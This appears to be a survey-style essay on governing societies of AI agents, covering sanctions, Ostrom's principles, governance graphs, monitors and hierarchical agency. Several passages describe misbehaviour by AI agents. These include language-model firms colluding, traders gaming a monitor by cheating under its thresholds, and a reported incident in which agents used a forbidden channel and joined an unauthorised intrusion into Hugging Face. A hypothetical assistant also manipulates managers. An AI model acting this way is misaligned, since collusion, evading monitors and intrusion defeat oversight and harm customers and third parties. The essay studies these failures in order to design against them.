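If an agent gains £100 from a breach and the monitor catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed £400 to deter it. False alarms raise this figure. If the monitor catches breaches with probability *p* but also fines honest agents with probability *q*, honest agents lose *qS* on average, so a fine *S* deters a breach worth *g* only if (*p* − *q*)*S* > *g*. With false alarms 5% of the time, the fine must exceed £500, and honest agents lose more than £25 on average each time the monitor checks them.

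Larger fines can only partly make up for less monitoring, because an owner can't pay more than it has and might replace an agent that has a bad record with a fresh copy. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose tying each agent's identity to a legal owner and requiring a deposit before the agent takes on risky work. Agents may also set penalties too low. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population when language models set the penalties, but larger fixed penalties displaced them.

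Sanctions also require someone to give up resources to punish others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied groups of seven agents that each received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Agents could join a group whose members could punish someone else by spending one token to take three away from them.

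If all seven agents join, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4, because contributing them would have returned only 4.6. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the agent loses 18 tokens, which is enough to deter it. If one of the six doesn't, the agent loses only 15, which is too little. Any of the others could spend extra, but each would rather somebody else did.

Some models cooperated without much punishment. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. People used about 1.7 units of punishment for every unit of reward, while Llama used 0.06. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens. All these models are now old, so the results support the claim that models can differ greatly more strongly than the claim that reasoning makes them selfish.

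In a later experiment, paying to punish left honest traders worse off. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 traders under eight sets of rules and gradually added agents that always cheated. Honest traders earned 1,209 in total with no rules and only 685 when they could pay to punish others. Ng and Shen blame free-riding on other traders' punishments, but if nobody had punished, earnings should have stayed near 1,209. The loss more likely came from honest traders punishing one another, although each set of rules was run only once.

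### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that any member could overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles common to institutions that had lasted. The last column applies them to the job queue in Anthropic's experiment, where agents sent millions of requests to a system that could handle very few.

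| Principle | Meaning | In a shared job queue |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and what it includes | Only registered agents may submit jobs |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the resource, and users' benefits reflect what they contribute | Limits follow the system's capacity |
| A say in the rules | Most people affected can help change the rules | Agents' owners vote on the limits |
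| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Owners can inspect a log of requests |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches | A warning, then a delay, then exclusion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Users can resolve conflicts quickly | Owners can appeal the same day |
| Freedom to organise | Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | The data centre accepts the owners' limits |
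| Nested layers | Large systems build on smaller groups with their own rules | Each team manages a share of the capacity |

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Compliance was easy to check, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them.

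Ostrom found that fragile and failed institutions met far fewer of her design principles than lasting ones did. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. But most of this evidence is observational. Communities that already get on well may find it easier both to write good rules and to preserve their pastures, so adopting the rules elsewhere might achieve less than these studies suggest.

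Nesting smaller authorities within larger ones allows each to handle problems of a different size. Farmers on one ditch can settle who opens the gate today, while a federation of farmers from many ditches divides the river's water. Authorities can also overlap, an arrangement Ostrom called polycentric. In her studies of American police, small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at services such as patrols, but sharing crime laboratories made sense. Overlap gives people a second place to complain when one authority fails, though authorities can contradict each other or leave a problem for another to solve.

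It is unclear how well Ostrom's principles transfer to AI agents. The largest communities she studied had about 15,000 members, many of whom expected their children to farm the same land. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) warns that agents can be easy to copy and replace, which weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce.

### Agents that share a lake

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tested whether language models could avoid using up a shared resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and in each of up to 12 rounds, agents choose their catches and then talk. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the remaining fish double each round, up to the lake's capacity, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can therefore take 10 each from a full lake indefinitely, but if each takes 20, none are left. Few models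 sustained the resource, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to not thinking through the long-term effects.

GovSim's original agents could only talk. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws, such as limits on catches, as short computer programs. Software checked each proposal, the agents voted, and the laws that passed applied in later rounds. Each agent needed 7 units a round to survive. Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition and counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

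| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for all five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking, with just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking to support only four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so this is only weak evidence for letting agents make their own rules. When the lake could not feed everyone, the agents often proposed laws to remove a member but rarely passed them. Removed members didn't count as starving, so such a law could turn a failure into a success.

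Starting with 100 units in a common treasury raised success in the harshest condition to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group removed at least one member. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, success was 15%. This wasn't significantly better than voting, even though every valid law to remove a member passed, perhaps because a law can pass easily and still come too late to save the resource.

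### Agreeing on what is punishable

Communities often punish without police, by shunning or boycotting offenders. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *What Is Law?* (2012) that this works only if people agree on what deserves punishment. Suppose a seller with two customers gains £100 by delivering shoddy goods and loses £60 for each customer who leaves, so only losing both would deter it. Leaving is inconvenient, so each customer will do it only if they expect the other to.

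If punishing a seller takes a boycott by two customers, it fails when one thinks the goods were shoddy and the other thinks they were merely late. Hadfield and Weingast therefore argue that a community needs a public authority to classify conduct as acceptable or punishable. The authority doesn't have to carry out the punishment, but its decisions must be clear, stable and general enough for people to predict what others will do. They must also reflect people's own concerns well enough that everyone whose help is needed has a reason to take part.

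People also need to know whether their neighbours still enforce the rules. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield (2019) suggested that "silly rules" can help. If people object when somebody wears the wrong hat, a newcomer learns at little risk that they probably punish theft too. Raphael Köster, Hadfield and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2022 with learning agents that gathered berries, some of them poisonous. The agents learned to enforce and follow a taboo on the poisonous berries more effectively when a harmless kind was also taboo, because they got more practice at punishing.

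The same process can support harmful rules. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a forbidden way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Designers therefore have to enforce the official rules and also watch for rules that agents develop themselves.

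### The governance graph

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can't be the only safeguard, since models may learn the wrong goals, hide them, or collude even when each is well aligned individually. The paper proposes a governance graph, which is a public, machine-readable description of an institution. The graph lists each status an agent can have, the evidence that moves it from one status to another, the resulting penalties, and the ways to regain good standing. The graph could provide the shared classification that Hadfield and Weingast describe.

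Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two firms sold the same two products, and each could make a different one more cheaply than its rival. Each round, each firm's language model chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. In earlier work with this kind of market, models had divided it without communicating, each taking over one product.

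The researchers compared no rules, a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and a governance graph. Under the governance graph, a program called the Oracle looked for suspicious patterns, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output together. A second program, the Controller, could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (with a minimum of $200), and finally a suspension. Firms could regain their standing by behaving well for several rounds.

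| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Firms' average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Average collusion was lower with the graph for all three models tested and all three pairings of different models. The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. The fines often came after the offence instead of preventing it, since 81 of the 90 governed runs had at least one warning or penalty.

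This is good evidence that enforcement changed the models' behaviour, but weaker evidence that it protected customers. The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and the Oracle monitored those same two things. The warnings also told firms to diversify. A firm could comply by making more of the product it was worse at, which would improve its score while wasting money. The main results cover market shares and profits but not what customers paid.

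The researchers' formula for deterrence compares the expected penalty with the extra profit from only one round of collusion. If firms can collude for ten rounds before a case opens, the penalty has to exceed the extra profit from all ten.

Ng and Shen adapted the design for their market of 18 traders. It came third of the eight sets of rules, with honest traders earning 1,288 compared with 1,209 under no rules. It made no difference before the cheats arrived. Honest traders earned the most, 1,556, with a mediator that carried out trades when both parties agreed to use it. Cheating was impossible in those trades, so there was nothing to detect or punish. But a mediator can't enforce every rule. For example, it can't stop two sellers from secretly dividing up a market.

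### Separating who sees what

Organisations also control their members by limiting what each can see. A company's auditor checks accounts that somebody else prepared, and journals may hide an author's name from reviewers. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) applies this to a system that writes documents. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft from source material. Another, the Corroborator, checks the draft's claims against the sources and sends it back if any lack support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100, and 85 is normally enough to pass. It can't see the sources, so it has to judge whether the text makes sense to a reader who hasn't seen them.

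The Critic has no tool for opening the sources, so it can't look at them even if another agent asks it to. Withholding the tool is more reliable than a written instruction, though the Critic may still pick up misleading information from the draft.

Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 tasks. The Corroborator judged that 52% of the 733 documents it checked contained unsupported claims. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and final drafts.

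In one case, the system had to write a literature review from search results that didn't contain the papers. The Composer at first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. By the fourth draft, the Composer refused to invent a review and suggested four alternatives, which the Critic scored at 85.

None of this shows that separation improved the documents, because the study did not compare the system with a single agent or with a Critic that could see everything. The system's own Critic gave the rising scores, and drafts had to score well to finish. Deciding by coin toss would also produce a nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites treats as a sign of real quality control. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, and the system wrote most of the paper about itself under Waites's direction.

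Splitting a job among agents can also leave an agent without information it needs. In the consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied, agents that handled only part of a job often overlooked its ethical problems.

### Proposals for larger populations

Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions of AI agents and applies them to scientific publishing. For example, anyone submitting papers would first have to earn credits by reviewing other people's, since agents could otherwise produce far more papers than anyone could check. Journals would judge a paper's soundness separately from its importance. People would set the research goals and acceptable risks, and agents would choose how to pursue those goals.

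Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that uses five of Ostrom's principles, but reports no results from it. The paper suggests testing institutions by giving the same agents the same tasks under different rules. This would avoid a weakness in Ostrom's evidence, which came from communities that differed in many ways besides their rules.

*Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the possibility that a network of specialised agents will become generally intelligent before any single system does. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

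- Market rules would keep agents in a controlled environment and charge them for harm to others. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material, for example, would pay a higher fee.
- Each agent would have to meet safety standards before entering.
- Human and automated monitors would look for dangerous patterns across the network and could pause it.
- Laws, insurance and international agreements would assign responsibility for harm.

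The market would also contain smaller markets with barriers between them, so that an agent allowed to run code could not directly call another with access to private data. This resembles Ostrom's nested layers, except that the barriers are meant to contain failures, not to give each group a say in its own rules. The framework is a proposal, and many of its parts don't yet exist. Checks at every barrier would slow useful work, and safer agents might lose customers to cheaper ones unless buyers pay more for certified safety.

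### How institutions fail

The case for using several safeguards depends on their failing for different reasons. If four safeguards each miss one harmful act in ten and fail independently, only one in 10,000 gets past them all. If the same flaw causes every miss, one in ten does. Shared flaws are a serious risk when the monitors run on the same model as the agents they check. The Corroborator can catch a false claim by comparing it with a source, but it may misread the source in the same way the Composer did. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording their judgements before they see one another's. Even this may not be enough if the models learned from similar data.

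Monitors can also take bribes. If a fine is £400 and the monitor keeps half, as in Törbel, any bribe between £200 and £400 leaves both the monitor and the offender better off than an honest report would. Raising the fine to £800 increases deterrence, but it also doubles the width of this range, since any bribe between £400 and £800 would then benefit both. A second monitor who can check the first one's decisions makes bribery riskier.

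Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues keep a permanent log of every penalty, so outsiders can check whether the Controller followed the rules. But the log doesn't prevent someone from writing the rules in their own favour. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central infrastructure and use it against everyone else.

Whoever designs the ballot can sway which rules agents adopt, as can whoever sets the order of voting. Rehm had agents vote on different versions of the same law to remove a member. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim. The gap remained when voters could read the full program.

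Agents may learn to satisfy the measure used to enforce a rule instead of the rule's purpose. Ng and Shen's version of the governance graph penalised a trader that cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades or cheated the same partner three times in five rounds. A trader could cheat in two of every five trades, choose different victims and never receive a warning. The experiment didn't test this strategy because its cheats always cheated.

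Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them over time. But agents can't follow a rule they don't know, and a community can't enforce one without agreeing on what it forbids. A partial solution is to publish what is forbidden but keep inspections unpredictable, as tax authorities do. In Ng and Shen's market, the rule could forbid all cheating, and a monitor could check trades at random. A trader would then risk a fine every time it cheated, including the first.

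## Groups that act as agents, and conflicts between levels

People say that a firm wants a larger market share or that a state distrusts its neighbour, and describing them this way often helps predict what they will do. Such a group is a composite agent, meaning that it is useful to describe the whole group as one agent although its members are agents too. The group's goals can differ from its members' goals. A supermarket may pursue higher profits even if the people who stack its shelves, and perhaps most of its managers, care mainly about their pay. Even a group that only counts its members' votes can end up opposing most of them.

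### When a group counts as an agent

Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what something will do from the laws of physics, from what its designer built it to do, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them. A group counts as an agent if the last method works well. It works for most corporations but not for a crowd in a shopping mall, which we can predict better from what each shopper wants and how people move in a confined space. Agency on this test comes in degrees. A university's tea appreciation society makes some plans, but it is a much weaker agent than a bank. Kulveit admits having no satisfactory account of what makes the difference.

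Others doubt that groups have goals at all. Lawyers have long argued about whether a legislature can intend anything. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, describes the difficulties: members have different intentions, no single mind holds a common one, and often nobody considered the question a court later has to answer. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups exist, or only individuals who coordinate their intentions.

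Dennett's test avoids this dispute, because a supplier can negotiate better by assuming that a firm wants to cut costs, whether or not the firm has a mind. But being able to predict a firm this way doesn't settle whom to blame, or whether the firm can bear responsibility or have rights. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) asks about responsibility and rights for both firms and AI systems, which it treats as two kinds of non-human agent.

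### Majorities of majorities

Suppose nine engineers work in three teams of three. Each team votes on whether to adopt a new tool, and the firm does what most teams want.

| | For | Against | Team's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team 1** | 2 | 1 | For |
| **Team 2** | 2 | 1 | For |
| **Team 3** | 0 | 3 | Against |
| **Total** | 4 | 5 | For, by two teams to one |

The firm adopts the tool, although most of its engineers oppose it. If three of the four supporters had worked in the same team and the fourth in another, only one team would have voted for the tool. So whoever assigns people to teams can decide the result without changing anyone's mind.

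Extra layers make this worse. If 27 people form nine teams, and the teams form three departments, eight votes (30%) can be enough to win. With two layers and large groups, a proposal needs just over half the votes in just over half the groups, so it can pass with the support of little more than a quarter of the people.

This happens because each team reports its decision but not its vote count. Nested authorities of the kind Ostrom recommended can avoid the problem by reporting the counts, here 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3, which add up to 4–5. Federations often choose not to do this, because they want each state to count as a member in its own right. The two results then measure support among different members, and somebody has to decide whether the engineers' support or the teams' support matters.

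### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes within a single group can also contradict each other. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to let their firm's assistant issue refunds without approval. They agree to allow this only if the assistant is accurate enough and the law permits it.

| | Accurate enough? | Legal? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
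| **Cara** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. It is not limited to majority voting. List and Pettit prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, treats everyone alike and handles every question in the same way.

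The example of the three directors shows why. Under these conditions, only the number of people behind an answer can matter. If two directors are enough to decide an answer, the board contradicts itself as in the table. Otherwise, the lone director must prevail on every question, because the board has to give an answer. The board would then agree with Cara that the assistant isn't accurate enough, and with Ann that it may issue refunds.

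The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but it concerns yes-or-no judgements rather than rankings. List and Pettit compare the two results in a 2004 sequel with the same main title and find that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

A board can avoid this inconsistency by voting on only some of the questions. It could vote on accuracy and legality and work out the decision from the answers, which would allow the refunds, or it could vote only on the decision, which would forbid them. The first method gives the board reasons it can state and apply to later cases, but it also gives Ben a reason to lie, because he opposes the refunds and can stop them by claiming that the assistant isn't accurate.

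*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma also disappears if we can line up the group's members so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. If Cara thought the assistant neither accurate nor legal, the order Ann, Ben, Cara would work. The majority would then agree with Ben on every question, so its answers would be consistent because his are. Similarly, the middle voter's favourite won when people chose a spending limit.

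List and Pettit's later book *Group Agency* (2011) builds on this result to explain how a group can have views of its own. A board that has to be consistent can't simply follow the majority view on every question. If it reasons from its stated premises, it may adopt a policy that two of its three directors oppose. We would then predict its next decision better from its past statements than from another poll of the directors.

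Something similar happens inside AI systems that combine several language-model components. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes one example in which the estimates gave each of the two conferences a 53% chance of winning the 2026 NBA Finals, for a total of 106%. For control of the US Senate, the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes added up to about 110%. Either 53% estimate could be sensible on its own, but a system that acted on both would accept bets that together lose money whoever wins.

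### Selection within and between groups

Selection at different levels can also favor different kinds of member. Suppose two groups contain cooperators, who help their group grow, and defectors, who benefit from that help without contributing. In Group 1, cooperators multiply by 2.0 and defectors by 2.2. Group 2 has fewer cooperators, so its cooperators multiply by only 1.0 and its defectors by 1.2.

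| | Cooperators | Defectors | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 80 → 160 | 20 → 44 | 80% → 78.4% |
| **Group 2** | 20 → 20 | 80 → 96 | 20% → 17.2% |
| **Both** | 100 → 180 | 100 → 140 | 50% → 56.25% |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups but gain ground overall, because the group that contains most of them grows much faster. The geneticist George Price found an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two effects:

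w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W × ΔZ)

Here Z is a group's initial share of cooperators, ΔZ is the change in that share, and W is how many times larger the group becomes. On the left, w̄ is the average growth and Δz̄ is the change in the overall share. The covariance, Cov, is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. E is the average over groups, which here all start at the same size.

Group 1 grows by a factor of 2.04 and Group 2 by 1.16, an average of 1.6. The covariance is 0.132 and the second term is −0.032. Dividing both by 1.6 gives the change in the cooperators' share: differences between groups added 8.25 percentage points, and competition within groups subtracted 2. The net gain is the 6.25 points in the table.

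The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate and the multipliers stay the same. The cooperators' share peaks at about 68% after five generations and drops below half after 15, because the defectors in Group 1 multiply faster than anyone else. For cooperation to survive, groups made up mostly of cooperators must keep forming, for example through successful groups splitting and cooperators joining one another.

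The equation also divides a change into parts without identifying its cause. If Group 1 had grown faster only because it lived on better land, every number above would be the same. To show that cooperation helps groups, we would have to change the share of cooperators while keeping the land the same.

A developer who trains teams of AI agents faces the same conflict. Copying the agents with the highest individual scores favours those that exploit their teammates. The developer can favour agents that help their teammates by copying the best teams whole, but learning is then usually slower because there are fewer units to choose from. For example, 100 agents in teams of five make only 20 teams.

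### What a theory of hierarchical agency would need

The examples so far use voting theory and evolutionary biology, and neither treats a group and its members as agents that try to influence each other. Kulveit thinks this is an important gap in alignment research. He helped found the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. Its 2022 post, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, points out that nearly all of game theory is "horizontal", meaning that it describes relations between players at the same level, such as two firms or two states. The group wants a "vertical" theory of how a composite agent and its parts affect each other. For example, a cult can become better at pursuing its goals by making its followers worse at pursuing theirs. A team and the company it belongs to may also compete for the loyalty of the same employee.

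Kulveit sets three requirements for such a theory. It should represent a group and its members by the same type of mathematical object, so that the group can itself be a member of a larger group. It should be able to describe real conflicts between levels, including cases where a group gains agency at the expense of its members. And its objects should have something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a corporation's goal of having more loyal staff.

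Existing theories meet some of these requirements. Social choice theory starts from individuals and combines their preferences, but the result is a ranking or a contract, which isn't an agent and so can't have goals for the people who produced it. In market models, influence runs both ways between traders and prices, but the models allow few other kinds of interaction. Kulveit also mentions Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant that can describe actions at several levels but is less suited to beliefs and goals.

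Kulveit thinks the most promising candidate is active inference, a theory from neuroscience that he explains in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report. If someone expects to be holding a cup and isn't, they can correct the mismatch by changing the expectation or by picking up the cup. An expectation that the brain doesn't change, such as normal body temperature, works as a goal. The theory thus treats beliefs and goals as the same type of thing, and higher and lower levels of the brain exchange predictions in both directions. Kulveit considers the theory unfinished and compares its state to that of physics in the 1920s.

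A commenter on the announcement objected that organisational economics already studies relations between a firm and its employees, managers and contractors, using plenty of game theory. They also warned that the field's lack of simple solutions may mean there are none. This is a fair objection to the idea that vertical relations are unexplored. But most of these models give goals to an owner and an employee and treat the firm as the arrangement between them, so they don't meet Kulveit's first requirement.

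*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) fits the vertical view because it draws the boundary of an agent between levels rather than between the body and the world outside. It treats the body and its surroundings as a single physical system and locates agency in a separate law that governs the system at a coarser level. But the lower level consists of physical processes without goals, so the two levels cannot have conflicting goals.

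### When the principal's own parts disagree

Much work on alignment assumes that the principal knows what it wants. The Prague group considers a principal made up of parts that want different things but share a picture of the world. Some mechanism, such as a vote, combines what the parts want. Such a principal could be a firm, or one person who wants both to sleep and to keep watching videos.

Suppose a firm has to decide whether to launch a product today. The launch is worth 3 to the sales department, 1 to the engineers and -9 to the lawyers. The departments would vote two to one for the launch, but it would lower their combined total by 5. An assistant that tries to do "what the firm wants" has to choose between following the vote and maximizing the total, and most definitions of alignment make that choice implicitly.

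An assistant that is good at satisfying the firm has a reason to make the departments agree, because agreement would make its job easier. It could find a compromise, such as a launch next month with better legal terms, or it could send managers reports that make the lawyers look obstructive until somebody dissolves their department. Both would count as success if the measure is how well the result matches the firm's wishes. The group warns that this kind of pressure on people to become consistent could be dangerous, and says that few researchers have studied it.

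Kulveit would like a formal theory that can distinguish people who run an "internal dictatorship", suppressing many of their own motives, from people who look for arrangements that their different desires can trust. He hopes such a theory could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. His post gives requirements for the theory but no formalism.

### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, has a similar aim. He wants a scale-free theory, one that applies equally to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. He calls his approach coalitional agency because it treats every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate.

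Ngo rejects Harsanyi's weighted sum as a description of such coalitions. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, the sum is either highest when one of them gets all the cake or the same however they divide it. Maximizing it therefore gives no reason to prefer a fair split. Since the parts of a coalition could misreport what they want, Ngo expects coalitions to adopt procedures that their parts have reasons to follow honestly, such as prediction markets for forming beliefs, auctions for choosing plans and votes for settling values.

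One objection is that parts forming a coalition would want a Pareto-optimal deal, and that maximising some weighted sum, with a coin toss to break ties, will generally produce one. Ngo answers that this holds only under ideal conditions. Each part gains by exaggerating how much it needs, and whichever one loses the toss has a reason to leave. People and firms face the same problems of misreporting and enforcement, and Ngo hypothesises that these problems also shape what goes on inside a single agent.

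Part of the idea now has a mathematical form. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an agent as a set of probabilities for different outcomes, such as the next word that a language model will write. As in active inference, an agent favours the outcomes it predicts, so agent *i* gives outcome *o* a utility of log Pᵢ(o). To form a group, they multiply the members' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that member's weight:

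P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights add up to 1, and the symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they also add up to 1. This is a logarithmic pool. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher with the group's probabilities than with its own. Here is an example with two members and equal weights.

| | Reports | Parcels | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
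| **Ann** | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| **Ben** | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| **Simple average** | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Ann's expected utility rises slightly, from −0.54 alone to −0.51 in the pool, and Ben also gains slightly. The pool makes their shared favourite more likely and the options either of them strongly dislikes less likely. With a simple average, both would fall to −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. Averaging has the same effect as drawing a member at random and letting that member decide, which harms everyone who dislikes the choice.

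They also prove that two members with different probabilities can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. Suppose Ann assigns 60% to reports and Ben assigns 80%. Any pool lies between these figures, so Ann gains because reports, which both favour, become more likely than she would make them, and Ben loses because they become less likely than he would. A group that benefits everyone needs at least three outcomes, and even then some sets of agents can't form such a group whatever their weights.

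Another theorem shows that a member can gain from joining a group even though one of the member's own parts loses. For example, a merger may benefit a department but hurt the team inside it that cared most about independence. So approval at one level doesn't guarantee approval at the level below, even when everybody at the higher level benefits.

The measure of benefit is odd, though, because Ann could do better without Ben. Her expected utility would be −0.22 if she chose reports every time, which is better than anything the pool offers. So part of the apparent benefit of cooperation is a benefit of being more decisive.

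An agent's behaviour alone can't reveal which parts it has. Lee and colleagues show that we can split any agent into any number of distinct subagents that pool to the same behaviour, which they see as a sign that the theory is flexible enough. Similarly, a commenter on the Prague group's announcement noted that we can describe a three-layer neural network as one agent or as three agents that send one another messages, and that training proceeds identically either way.

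The paper's main application is the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to play a helpful character makes a hostile opposite easier to bring out. If training gives more weight to a helpful character without taking weight from similar ones, and the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, the theorem implies that some opposed character must also gain weight. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since something has to cancel the added helpfulness. In the same framework, bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more, to a first approximation, than only reinforcing the helpful one. Whether this works for a real model depends on whether its behaviour combines characters in the way the theory assumes.

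### Collective intent and organic alignment

In a comment on Kulveit's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a test for when several agents act as one. Under her test, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. A group acts as one agent if its members' choices, treated as one joint choice, meet the same condition.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Ann's choice can show intent, because tossing is her best option if she wants the coins to match and believes that Ben will anticipate and counter any definite choice. Ben's choice can show intent in the same way, but their joint choice can't. Two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so for any common goal, tossing is worth the average of the four results, and choosing the best one is at least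 as good.

The test shows that a group of agents need not be an agent, but it is too easy to pass. Two strangers in different cities who both show heads would pass, because their joint choice is the best one for a group that wants two heads. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full version would first need a better theory of single agents. One improvement might be to check whether the same goal still explains the group's choices when circumstances change, which would rule out the strangers.

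Softmax, a company led by Emmett Shear, hopes to learn through experiments how groups become agents. Its *Align to flourish* contrasts "hierarchical alignment", in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules, with "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. Softmax's model for organic alignment is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different jobs but both keep the organism alive. The company argues that hierarchical alignment fails when the person or rule at the top is wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter than whoever is in charge.

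The plan is to train agents in simple game worlds until they align in small groups, then let those groups act as the members of larger ones. This is the most ambitious of the four approaches and has produced the least so far. *Align to flourish* contains no formal definitions or results. A published simulation in which such groups form and stay together would be the first real evidence for the approach.

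The comparison with the body is also limited, because AI agents from competing firms lack the common interest that most of a body's cells share. These cells carry the same genes and can pass them on only through the body's reproductive cells, which removes most of the advantage of defecting. Where cells do escape control, selection within the body favours those that divide fastest, and the result is cancer. Bodies also discard cells by the million, so a group could flourish as an organism does while treating its members in ways that no person would accept.

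Very few people work on these questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, groups Kulveit, Ngo and Softmax with full-stack alignment and estimates that the whole category has five to ten full-time researchers.

### Which boundary matters most

The Prague group uses the term "alignment interface" for any boundary between systems with different goals, such as the one between developers and their AI or between an AI company and a government. Researchers usually study one boundary at a time, and may assume, for example, that once developers have aligned a powerful system with themselves, it will help solve the political problems. The group thinks it fairly likely that the problems interact strongly. An AI system that is very good at understanding and persuading people would affect politics, which affects what developers may build. *AI Organizations Are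 More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* also provides some evidence of interaction inside firms, since Claude models that behaved well alone behaved worse in teams.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, objected in the comments on the announcement. He called the boundary between developers and one AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal, and vastly qualitatively different" compared with the others. In his view, stopping an employee from selling code to a rival is a serious problem, but solving it takes none of the skills needed to build a very intelligent system that doesn't kill people. He suspected that researchers turn to the other boundaries because those look easier. He allowed that better governance could make the world better able to use a technical breakthrough, if one came.

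A member of the group replied that Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, while the group expects mostly gradual change. If progress is gradual, the most powerful AI system will still be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, and others will resist if it tries to take over. By then, AI will also have changed politics a great deal. Safety would then depend on how the many AI systems, firms and governments deal with one another, as well as on how a single laboratory trains its model.

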